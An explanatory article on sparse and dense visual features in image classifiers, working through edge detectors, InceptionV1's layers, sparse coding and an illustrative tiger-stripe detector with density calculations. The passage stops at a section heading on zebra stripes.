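# Sparse and dense visual features in image classifiers: edge detectors, tiger stripes and how often features fire

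## What visual features are, and what makes one sparse or dense

A visual feature is a property of an image that a neural network represents internally, such as an edge at a particular angle, a patch of fur or the stripes of a tiger. Image classifiers, which assign labels like "tabby cat" to photographs, learn these features during training, without a programmer specifying them. Researchers call a feature dense if it is often active and sparse if it is rarely active. Edge features are dense because almost every photograph contains edges, whereas a feature for tiger stripes is active on very few. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks care about this difference because how often a feature is active affects how a network stores it.

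### From pixels to activations

A classifier learns from labelled photographs, and the standard collection is ImageNet-1k. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. A single class therefore makes up at most about 0.1% of the training set. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. The classes are far from an even sample of the visual world. Dog breeds account for 120 of them, so at least about 7% of the training images show a dog.

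Much of what researchers know about individual visual features comes from InceptionV1, a network trained on these images. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The combined top five predictions from seven copies of the network missed the correct label on 6.67% of test images. Newer networks are much more accurate, but InceptionV1 remains useful for research because it has been studied so closely. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) is a recent study of it.

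InceptionV1 takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. It transforms these numbers in a series of steps called layers, and a layer's outputs are its activations. Most of the computation is convolution. The first layer has 64 filters, each of which covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels and so has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then moves the window two pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, which show where in the image the filter's pattern appears and how strongly.

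A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows every convolution. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). This matters for measuring how often a filter is active, because the filter will often output exactly zero for a window that lacks its pattern.

Later layers apply filters to the activations of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a curve or curves that form a circle. In deeper layers, the grid is smaller and there are more filters. The layer that interpretability researchers call mixed3b has a grid of 28 by 28 positions and 480 channels, one for each filter. The last such layer has 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes 1,000 class scores from the averages.

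In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron. A neuron in mixed3b therefore has 784 activations for a single photograph, one at each position. Each position has 480 activations, one from each neuron, which together form the position's activation vector.

Vision transformers produce a similar arrangement without sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts an image into square patches and handles them the way a language model handles words. An image of height *H* and width *W*, cut into patches *P* pixels on a side, gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in the smallest version described), adds information about the patch's position, and puts one extra vector in front, the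 class token, which it later uses to predict the label. Researchers call all of these vectors tokens.

Vision transformers differ from InceptionV1 in two ways that affect what it means for a feature to be active. Attention lets tokens exchange information across the whole image, so the vector at a patch of sky can carry information about a dog elsewhere in the picture, whereas a position in an early convolutional layer reflects only a small window of pixels. Vision transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that turns many negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of exact zeros, so the boundary between active and inactive is less clear.

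### Features as directions

A feature is hard to define exactly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully satisfied with any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car", though "cat" and "car" themselves seem more basic. The second requires a feature to be a concept that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not. The third, which they had in mind as they wrote, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular.

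In practice most researchers work with a looser idea, which is that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the activation vector *x* at a position as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is one feature's fixed direction, and each *f* is that feature's activation, a number for how strongly the feature is present. A position on the edge of a furry animal might have large activations for "boundary" and "fur" and zeros for nearly all other features. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such a sum describes a network well. It covers only how features combine into activation vectors, so the computation that gets from pixels to "fur" can be as complicated as the network allows.

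A neuron is also a direction, the one in which only that neuron's activation changes. So a feature can coincide with a neuron, and in image classifiers it often does. One possible reason is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' directions special. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested whether these directions are special by randomly rotating a layer's activations. The rotated activations were just as useful for telling images apart, but far fewer single units matched recognisable concepts, which would not have happened if all directions were equally meaningful.

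Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. But a neuron can also respond to several features whose directions don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each lie along one of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

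How often a neuron fires shows how often a feature is active only if the neuron responds to that feature alone. If a neuron responds to two unrelated features, each active on 1% of inputs, it fires on 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of inputs. A neuron that responded to fifty such features would fire on about 40% of inputs and look like a detector for something common.

### Density, sparsity and L0

The density of a feature is the share of inputs on which its activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Its sparsity is one minus its density. Elhage and colleagues define the sparsity *S* of a feature as the probability that it is zero, so its density is 1 − *S*, which equals 1 for a feature that is always active. They generated the data for their experiments and could set *S* as they liked. To measure density in a real classifier, researchers have to run images through the network and count how many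 push the feature's activation above the threshold.

Density is different from the occurrence rate, which is the share of inputs that contain the property. The density of a tiger-stripe detector is higher than the occurrence rate of tiger stripes if the detector also fires on window blinds, and may be lower if it misses tigers in shadow.

A third quantity, L0, is the average number of features active on one input. An invented example with four photographs and three features shows how the quantities relate.

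| Photograph | Edge | Grass | Tiger stripes | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lawn | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tiger | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3 |
| White plate | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Density | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | L0 = 1.75 |

The right-hand column averages 7/4 = 1.75, and the three densities also add up to 1.75. Both calculations count the nonzero cells in the table, the first by row and the second by column, and divide by the number of photographs. So L0 always equals the sum of the densities, whether or not the features tend to occur together. A layer with 1,000 features of density 0.01 has an L0 of 10.

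A low L0, the average number of features active at once, does not mean that every feature is sparse. Ten features that are always active, alongside 990 that never are, give an L0 of 10. Dividing L0 by the number of features gives only their average density. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The paper decomposes CLIP's activations with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each of these units, known as latents, is a candidate feature. Typically, between 300 and 700 of the 49,152 latents were active on an image patch, so the average latent was active on roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of patches. Some latents could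 have been far more common and others far rarer.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" also has uses that have little to do with rare features. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) lists three kinds of sparsity that neuroscience names separately. Lifetime sparsity means a neuron seldom fires. Population sparsity means few neurons fire at once. Connection sparsity means neurons have few connections to one another. In an artificial network, this means few nonzero weights.

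Connection sparsity is unrelated to how often a feature is active, but the two are easy to confuse when reading the literature. Szegedy and colleagues discuss sparsity at length in the paper that introduced InceptionV1, and they mostly mean sparse connections.

Lifetime sparsity describes a column of the table above (one feature across many images), and population sparsity describes a row (one image across many features). Their averages rise and fall together because they are computed from the same cells, but individual columns and rows can differ in sparsity. For example, if 1,000 features all fire on the same 1% of images and no others, each feature is sparse, but each of those images activates all 1,000. When researchers call a feature sparse, they mean lifetime sparsity.

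*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses "sparsity" to mean the share of images on which a latent is active. A latent with high "sparsity" in this sense fires often, which is the opposite of the word's usual meaning.

### A scale without a natural cut-off

No particular density separates sparse features from dense ones. A feature active on 90% of images is clearly dense and one active on 0.01% is clearly sparse, but one active on 5% could be called either, depending on the comparison. Sparsity is also a matter of degree in neuroscience. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) places sparse coding between two extremes, one in which each stimulus activates a substantial proportion of the cells and one in which a single neuron represents each object. Its model of neurons in the human medial temporal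 lobe, a region involved in memory, describes their sparsity with a continuous distribution.

Some evidence from vision networks might suggest a gap between rare and common features. When Lim and colleagues plotted how often each latent in CLIP fired against how strongly, they saw a large cluster of rare, weak latents, a large cluster of frequent, strong ones, and a small cluster between them. But many of the rare, weak latents had no discernible meaning, so the gap may reflect which latents the autoencoder had trained successfully more than a divide between rare and common properties. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that most latents in vision transformers activate infrequently, which fits a scale with most features towards its sparse end.

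How sparse or dense a feature is depends on the threshold. In the invented table, raising the threshold from zero to 0.5 cuts the edge feature's density from 1.00 to 0.50 but doesn't change the densities of the grass and tiger-stripe features. A higher threshold excludes weak activations, so it most affects features that are often weakly active.

Some methods fix the density of features in advance. Zhou and colleagues gave every unit its own threshold, set so that the unit exceeded it at exactly 0.5% of positions. This is a sensible way to find where each unit responds most strongly, but it gives all units the same density, whether they detect sky or bicycle wheels. Joseph and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders to keep only the 64, 128 or 256 strongest latents on each token. That setting determines the average density of the latents, so we can learn about the images only from the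 differences between latents.

The choice of what to count matters at least as much. An input can be a whole image or a single position in one, and the same feature can have very different densities under the two counts. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of patches in a transformer with 196 patches per image, and an image counts as active if at least one of its patches is. If the active patches are scattered independently, the feature is active on 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 86%, of images. If they fill some images completely and leave the others empty, it is active on 1% of images. Both cases have the same density per patch, so that number alone doesn't determine the density per image. Counting by image raises the density more for small, scattered properties such as edges than for large, concentrated ones.

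Researchers differ in how they use patches and whole images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) trains its autoencoders on patches and notes that the usual practice is to train on representations of whole images. Lim and colleagues record activations for each patch, then count how many patches in each image exceed a small threshold. The choice of positions can also skew a count. Most positions in InceptionV1, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often to save computation. A density calculated from that sample would probably be too high for any feature that fires mainly at strongly activated positions. Density is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, the unit counted and how the inputs were chosen.

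## Edge detectors: a worked example of common features

An edge is a place in an image where brightness or colour changes sharply, such as the line where a roof meets the sky. The calculation for detecting one is short enough to do by hand, and it helps explain why an edge detector can be active somewhere in almost every photograph but inactive at most positions within it.

### An edge detector by hand

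Engineers designed edge detectors long before networks learned them. One of the best known is the Sobel filter, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, or kernel. The version for vertical edges has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1).

Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the kernel lies over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with columns of brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The top row contributes (−1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.6. The middle row contributes twice as much, 1.2, and the bottom row another 0.6, so the sum is 2.4. A bias of −0.5 reduces this to 1.9, and the ReLU leaves that value unchanged because it is positive.

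*A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) describes the kernel as a difference across the edge, combined with mild smoothing along it in the ratio 1:2:1. The smoothing reduces the influence of a single stray pixel. When each column has a single brightness, the sum is four times the difference in brightness between the right and left columns. With a bias of −0.5, the detector then fires only if the right column is brighter than the left by more than 0.125.

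| Patch | Weighted sum | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Same, but faint (0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge, bright at lower right | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Bright left, dark right (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | −2.4 | −2.9 | 0 |

A uniform patch gives 0 whatever its brightness, because the nine weights add up to zero. The diagonal edge still produces a fairly large activation, so the detector's output alone can't distinguish a strong diagonal edge from a weaker vertical one. A network needs several detectors at different angles to tell them apart.

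A more serious limitation is that the filter misses the reversed edge in the last row of the table. This edge is as strong as the original, but its sum is large and negative, so the ReLU outputs 0, the same as for a blank wall. To detect it, a network needs a second filter with the sign of every weight flipped, which gives 1.9 for the reversed edge and 0 for the original.

### Why first-layer filters come in pairs

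Trained networks do learn such pairs. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, examined AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For each filter, they looked for the most nearly opposite filter in the same layer, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for filters with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Among random filters, even the most opposed partners had similarities only slightly below zero. In AlexNet's first layer the similarities were much more negative, and many filters had a partner that looked like their photographic negative. The effect faded in deeper layers.

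Shang and colleagues suspected that the ReLU caused the pairing, so they replaced it with a function that applies a ReLU to both *x* and −*x* and keeps both results. This lets a single filter detect an edge of either contrast. When they trained networks with the new function, the pairs disappeared, which is good evidence that the paired filters compensate for the ReLU. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with the new function, half as many filters and about half as many parameters misclassified 8.37% of test images, compared with 9.17% for the original.

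### From Gabor filters to object boundaries

The edge filters that networks learn are usually larger and smoother than Sobel's. Most resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the sides. For vertical stripes, the weight at horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y* is

*w*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2*s*²) × cos(2π*x*/*T* + θ)

The exponential makes the pattern fade with distance from the centre, at a rate set by *s*. The cosine makes the stripes. *T* is the distance between neighbouring bright stripes, and θ sets their position. Shifting θ by half a cycle flips the sign of every weight, so negating a Gabor filter gives another Gabor filter.

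The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units. A colour-contrast unit responds where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. It can therefore detect an edge between two regions of equal brightness, which a filter that measures only brightness would miss. Both kinds of unit are rather messy in InceptionV1, possibly because the network predates training techniques that help early layers learn.

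Networks other than InceptionV1 also learn these types of filter. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the first layers of convolutional networks often learn oriented edge and blob detectors, whatever the task. *The Shape of Events* (2026) identifies Gabor-like edge detectors among the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a deeper network than InceptionV1.

InceptionV1's second layer has complex Gabor units, named after the complex cells of the visual cortex. They respond to an edge at a particular angle but are much less sensitive to its exact position and to which side is dark. This is because they add up several first-layer Gabor filters of similar orientation, including opposite pairs. For example, whichever side of the edge is dark, one of the two Sobel filters above gives 1.9 and the other gives 0, so their sum is 1.9. Opposite pairs also reduce sensitivity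 to position. As an edge moves across a Gabor filter's stripes, the filter's response swings from positive to negative, and the opposite filter is active exactly where the first is not.

Max pooling, a step between the first and second layers, adds to this tolerance. It keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so a pattern can move within the window without changing the output.

Each unit in the third layer combines a 3-by-3 block of positions, which lets it respond to arrangements of edges. About 25% of the layer's 192 units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to the short stripes of a Gabor filter. They also respond moderately to incomplete versions of the line, such as a small curve that runs along it for part of its length. The layer also has corner detectors and tiny curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement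 model* (2025) also found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) interprets InceptionV1's curve detectors as pieces of one continuous representation of a curve's orientation.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer, mixed3a, that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers, in sharp focus, against a blurred background. The two sides may have the same average brightness and colour, so these neurons can detect transitions that edge and colour-contrast filters miss.

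To check this interpretation, the researchers generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated them. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. This selectivity comes from their weights to the preceding layer, where one group of units responds to fine textures in general and another to coarse ones. Fine-texture units excite a high-low frequency detector from one side of its window and inhibit it from the other, while coarse-texture units do the reverse. The Sobel filter uses the same left-minus-right arrangement to compare brightness instead of texture.

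A change in texture doesn't always mark the end of an object. High-low frequency detectors also fire where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. Edges can mislead in the same way, since a checked shirt has hundreds of edges and only a few lie on its outline. Boundary detectors in the fifth layer, mixed3b, deal with this by combining edges, colour contrast, the ends of lines and changes in texture. High-low frequency detectors of both polarities strongly excite one vertical boundary detector, so it responds in much the same way whichever side has the finer texture. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Some connections are inhibitory, so a texture change can count as evidence against a pattern that requires an unbroken surface.

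The same researchers found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found likely examples in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, so the detectors don't seem to depend on ImageNet's mix of objects.

Each of these steps should also affect how often units fire. The two Sobel filters are never active at the same position, so if each fires at 0.1% of positions, a unit that adds them fires at 0.2%. Accepting alternatives, as complex Gabors and boundary detectors do, makes a unit denser, while requiring several pieces to line up, as a line detector does, makes it sparser.

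### Dense by image, sparse by position

Suppose the hand-made detector moves one pixel at a time over an image of 58 by 58 pixels. It has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, the same number as a channel in InceptionV1's second or third layer. If the left half of the image is dark and the right half bright, the detector fires at two positions in every row, because the edge can fall on either side of the kernel's middle column. The detector is therefore active at 112 positions, or 3.6%, even though the edge runs the full height of the image. The image as a whole still counts as active.

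Across many images, the gap between the share of positions where a detector fires and the share of images where it fires can be much wider. If a detector fires at 0.1% of positions and the positions are independent, the chance that it fires at none of an image's 3,136 positions is 0.999³¹³⁶, or about 4%, so about 96% of images would activate it.

| Density by position | Average active positions per image | Density by image, if positions are independent |
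|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 1% | 31 | over 99.99% |

A detector can therefore be inactive at 999 out of 1,000 positions and still be dense by image. Sampling only a few positions per image hides this. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on ten positions from each image. With ten random positions per image, the detector in the third row would appear to fire in only about 1% of images.

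Treating the detectors as independent is a simplification, however. Edges are continuous, so a detector that fires at one position is likely to fire at the next one along. The number of edges also varies between photographs, and a street scene has far more than a foggy sky. *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images* (2017) points out that responses are also correlated when a set of edge filters has more members than it needs to describe an image.

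If the detector that fires at 0.1% of positions fires only in runs of ten, an average image has 0.31 runs, and the share of active images falls from 96% to about 27%. If it fires at 1% of positions in runs of ten, the share is again about 96%. Edge detectors are dense by image because ordinary photographs contain many separate edges at most angles, so they have many chances to fire even if the active positions come in runs.

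### How sparse by position depends on the threshold

Measurements from AlexNet complicate the claim that edge detectors are sparse by position. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017), a study of saving memory during training, counted the nonzero activations in each layer of the network over 50 images. In the first layer, which has 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions, about 50% of activations were nonzero. That share stayed within two percentage points of 50% throughout training.

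The share is more likely to be near half because real surfaces are never perfectly uniform than because half of all positions contain a clear edge. Without a bias, the Sobel detector would fire wherever the right side of a patch was even slightly brighter than the left, which would happen about half the time on a plain but grainy wall. Filters with random weights would also give positive sums about half the time, which fits the finding that the share was already near 50% when training began. At a threshold of zero, the density of a first-layer filter may therefore depend more on its bias than on edges.

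The sizes of the responses support this reading. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) applied Gabor filters and AlexNet's first-layer filters to thousands of satellite images, everyday photographs and synthetic brain scans, then tested which probability distributions described the results. A flexible family that allows for a sharp peak near zero and long tails fitted every dataset substantially better than the standard bell curve. In such a distribution, most responses are close to but not exactly zero, and a few are very large. Raising the threshold slightly can then remove a large share of the activations while keeping the ones that mark strong edges.

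By contrast, *Compressing DMA Engine* found that pooling always increased density, as we would expect, since a pooled activation is zero only if every activation in its window is zero. Counting by image is the extreme case, where the window covers the whole picture.

### How rarely one edge is needed at one place

The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field approached the question from another direction in the 1990s. They had no classifier and no labels. They asked what set of patterns would describe natural scenes if each small patch had to be described with as few of them as possible, a method known as sparse coding. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

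patch ≈ *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + …

Each *g* is a pattern that stays the same for all patches, and each *a* is a coefficient that changes from one patch to the next. The method looks for patterns and coefficients that minimise

*E* = (squared error of the reconstruction) + λ Σ log(1 + (*aᵢ*/σ)²)

where σ is a scaling constant and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The logarithm makes it cheaper to concentrate activity in a few coefficients. With σ = 1, a single coefficient of 1 costs log 2, or about 0.69. Two coefficients of 0.71 have the same total when squared but cost about 0.81.

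During training, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed while it finds the best coefficients for each patch. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field used 192 patterns and patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs so that broad variations in brightness wouldn't dominate the error. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patches, and nearly all had become small, oriented and selective for a particular scale, much like Gabor filters. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance in the images.

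Olshausen and Field tested whether their method would produce edges from any data by running it on artificial images made of isolated pixels, of gratings that spanned the whole image, or of Gabor patterns. Each time, it recovered the components the images were made from, so the edge-like patterns must have come from the photographs. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) reports that sparse coding of 12-by-12 patches also always gives edge-like filters.

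The edge detectors depended on sparsity as well as on the photographs. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like edges. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field explain that these correlations are not enough to capture oriented structure, which involves at least three pixels at once. They illustrate this with a drawing of squiggly lines. A synthetic image that matched the drawing's pairwise statistics contained no lines, but one that matched the statistics of its 3-by-3 blocks did.

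The kurtosis of the coefficients gives an indication of how rarely one oriented edge is needed at one place. Kurtosis rises as more values lie close to zero and a few lie far from it. It was 20 for the learned patterns and 7 for random ones, so a typical learned pattern was nearly unused on most patches and strongly used on a few. This doesn't give a density, since many of the small coefficients were probably not exactly zero. The method also rewards sparsity directly, which partly explains the high kurtosis. But random patterns under the same sparsity penalty had a much lower kurtosis, which suggests that edges are a compact way to describe natural scenes.

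Sparse coding also differs from a convolutional layer in two ways that affect how often a detector fires. First, its patterns compete, so if two overlapping patterns could both account for an edge, the penalty favours using only the better one. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) describes this as recruiting only the patterns needed for a given input. Convolutional filters don't compete like this, so a single edge can activate several filters with similar angles, and each will fire more often than needed. Second, each of Olshausen and Field's patterns belongs to one place in the patch, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere. An edge can therefore be rarely needed at any one place and still activate a convolutional filter somewhere in nearly every image.

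Networks can also learn this kind of code without an explicit penalty. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images after adding random noise. The training objective didn't reward sparsity, but fewer neurons were active as the noise increased, and the networks developed Gabor filters and detectors for spots that contrast with their surroundings. The neurons' biases also became more negative. Bricken's explanation is that a negative bias keeps a neuron off most of the time, which stops noise from passing through it, while a strong match with the neuron's pattern can still push it well above zero. Similarly, the bias of −0.5 in the Sobel example removes the faint edge and keeps the strong one.

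## Tiger stripes: a worked example of rare features

Few photographs contain tigers, so a detector for tiger stripes should be active far less often than an edge detector. The size of the difference depends partly on how many training images contain tigers.

### How common tiger stripes are

ImageNet-1k has a class for tigers. No class makes up more than about 0.1% of the training images. The figures below assume that the tiger class has 1,300 images, the maximum.

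The size of the tiger class is only a rough guide to the number of tiger images in the training set. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training images of several classes. It classified as tigers 99.2% of the images in the tiger class and 23.8% of those in the "tiger cat" class, which is supposed to contain domestic cats with striped coats. Kisel and colleagues trust the second figure as an estimate of the share of real tigers in that class. If both classes have 1,300 images, they contain about 1,600 images of tigers (1,290 + 309), or 0.12% of the training set.

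Mistakes like this are common because the annotators only had to confirm that an image matched a proposed label, without being offered alternatives. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found that 12.3% of ImageNet-1k's wildlife images are mislabeled.

Stripes in general are more common than tiger stripes. The tiger, zebra and tiger cat classes together have up to 3,900 images, or 0.30% of the training set, and adding the tabby class brings this to 0.41%. The true share of images with stripes must be higher, because striped shirts, awnings and fish appear in other classes. We can't tell how much higher from the labels, since each image has only one. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, show objects from more than one class.

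Tiger stripes are even rarer when counted by position than by image. If a tiger's coat fills 30% of the average tiger photograph, tiger stripes occupy about 0.04% of all positions. In a layer with 784 positions per image, they would appear in about 25% of images if those positions were scattered independently. They appear in only 0.12% because, unlike edges, they occur in large patches.

### Combining stripes with colour

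Suppose an earlier layer gives each position two scores between 0 and 1, one for stripes and one for orange. A simple tiger-stripe detector adds them, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU:

activation = ReLU(stripes + orange − 1.5)

| Patch | Stripes | Orange | Sum minus 1.5 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ginger cat | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
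| Tiger in shadow | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Clownfish | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Neither score can reach 1.5 alone, so the detector fires only if both are high. It still misses the tiger in shadow and mistakenly fires on the clownfish, which also has stripes and a lot of orange.

The bias makes the detector fire only on things that are both striped and orange. With the same weights and a bias of −0.5, it would output 1.5 for the tiger, 0.5 for the zebra and 0.7 for the ginger cat, so it would fire on anything striped or orange.

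Suppose that 3% of positions are striped and 5% are orange, that the two properties are independent, and that each score is either 0 or 1. With a bias of −1.5, the detector fires only where both properties are present, which is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15% of positions. With a bias of −0.5, it fires where at least one is present, which is 3% + 5% − 0.15% = 7.85% of positions, making it about 50 times as dense.

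Each added requirement makes a combination rarer. If 10% of positions show fur, independently of the other two properties, a detector for orange, striped fur would fire at 0.015% of positions. This is one reason features in later layers, which are often more specific, tend to be sparser.

But real properties are rarely independent. If half of all striped positions were orange, the two-part detector would fire at 1.5% of positions, ten times the earlier figure. Requiring fur as well would rule out the clownfish but hardly any tigers, so it would lower the density by much less than a factor of ten.

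Trained networks combine colour with texture. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes the four neurons most relevant to strawberries in an intermediate layer of InceptionV1. In order of importance, they respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and natural objects with a triangular shape. InceptionV1 also has black-and-white detectors in mixed3a. Nearly all their large weights are negative connections from colour units, so they fire where colour is absent. Replacing the orange score in the tiger-stripe detector with the output of one of these would turn it into a zebra-stripe detector.

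The stripe score would probably need more than one layer of its own, because a Gabor filter in the first layer responds to a single edge as well as to a striped coat. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, tested at which layer a version of AlexNet begins to distinguish textures from simpler patterns. They used artificial textures modelled on 15 real ones, along with noise images that had the same amount of coarse and fine detail but none of the texture's structure. For each unit they calculated

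(response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

which is zero for a unit that responds equally to both. The average was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. With random weights in both layers, the second layer's average fell to 0.01, so its preference for textures came from training and not from the network's architecture alone.

### Stripes and fur in InceptionV1

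There doesn't seem to be a published neuron or latent that responds specifically to tiger stripes, so the detector above is only an illustration. The nearest documented case is a "tiger stripe" concept in InceptionV1, which *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents in a demonstration of software for exploring a network.

The software takes 50 images from a class and cuts each one into segments at three levels of detail. It runs the segments through the network up to a layer called mixed4c, then groups segments with similar activations into ten clusters. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and a person can look through its segments to see what they have in common.

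A cluster showing tiger stripes counted more strongly against the label "tiger cat" than any other cluster for that class. InceptionV1 had also classified 11 images labelled "tiger cat" as tigers, and all 11 appeared to show tigers. This fits OpenCLIP's estimates that about four in five of the tigers in the two classes are labelled "tiger". A network trained on those labels should learn that tiger stripes make "tiger" more likely than "tiger cat". Huang and colleagues suggest a different reason: the tigers in the mislabelled images tend to be small, so the network has trouble detecting their stripes.

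The zebra class gave clearer results. Its three most influential clusters were all stripe patterns. The network misclassified one photograph in which the zebras were very small as a llama, apparently because the image was mostly grass and sky. The zebra clusters also resembled clusters from the lionfish class, so a general stripe feature is useful for several classes and should be denser than one that only helps to recognise tigers.

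But unlike a detector, a cluster of image segments has no activation to compare with a threshold, so it has no density. The software also makes ten clusters for every class, regardless of how many concepts the network uses, and many of the tiger cat clusters looked random or incomprehensible.

InceptionV1 does have oriented fur detectors, in layer mixed3b, which respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like a parting in a person's hair. They combine simpler fur units from mixed3a, arranged so that the fur converges in the right way. Like the tiger-stripe detector, they need several pieces of evidence at once, but the pieces must also be in the right places relative to one another.

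The researchers who catalogued these layers think the fur detectors probably exist because of ImageNet's focus on dogs. Kisel and colleagues put dog breeds at more than 10% of the dataset, which would make dogs at least 80 times as common as tigers. Many other animals have fur too. Training the same network on a version of ImageNet without dogs would directly test this explanation.

More specific animal features seem to appear later in the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports latents in mixed4d and mixed4e, the two layers after mixed4c, that seem to respond to particular species. If InceptionV1 has a tiger-stripe latent, these layers would be a sensible place to look for it.

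### Testing whether stripes matter for zebras

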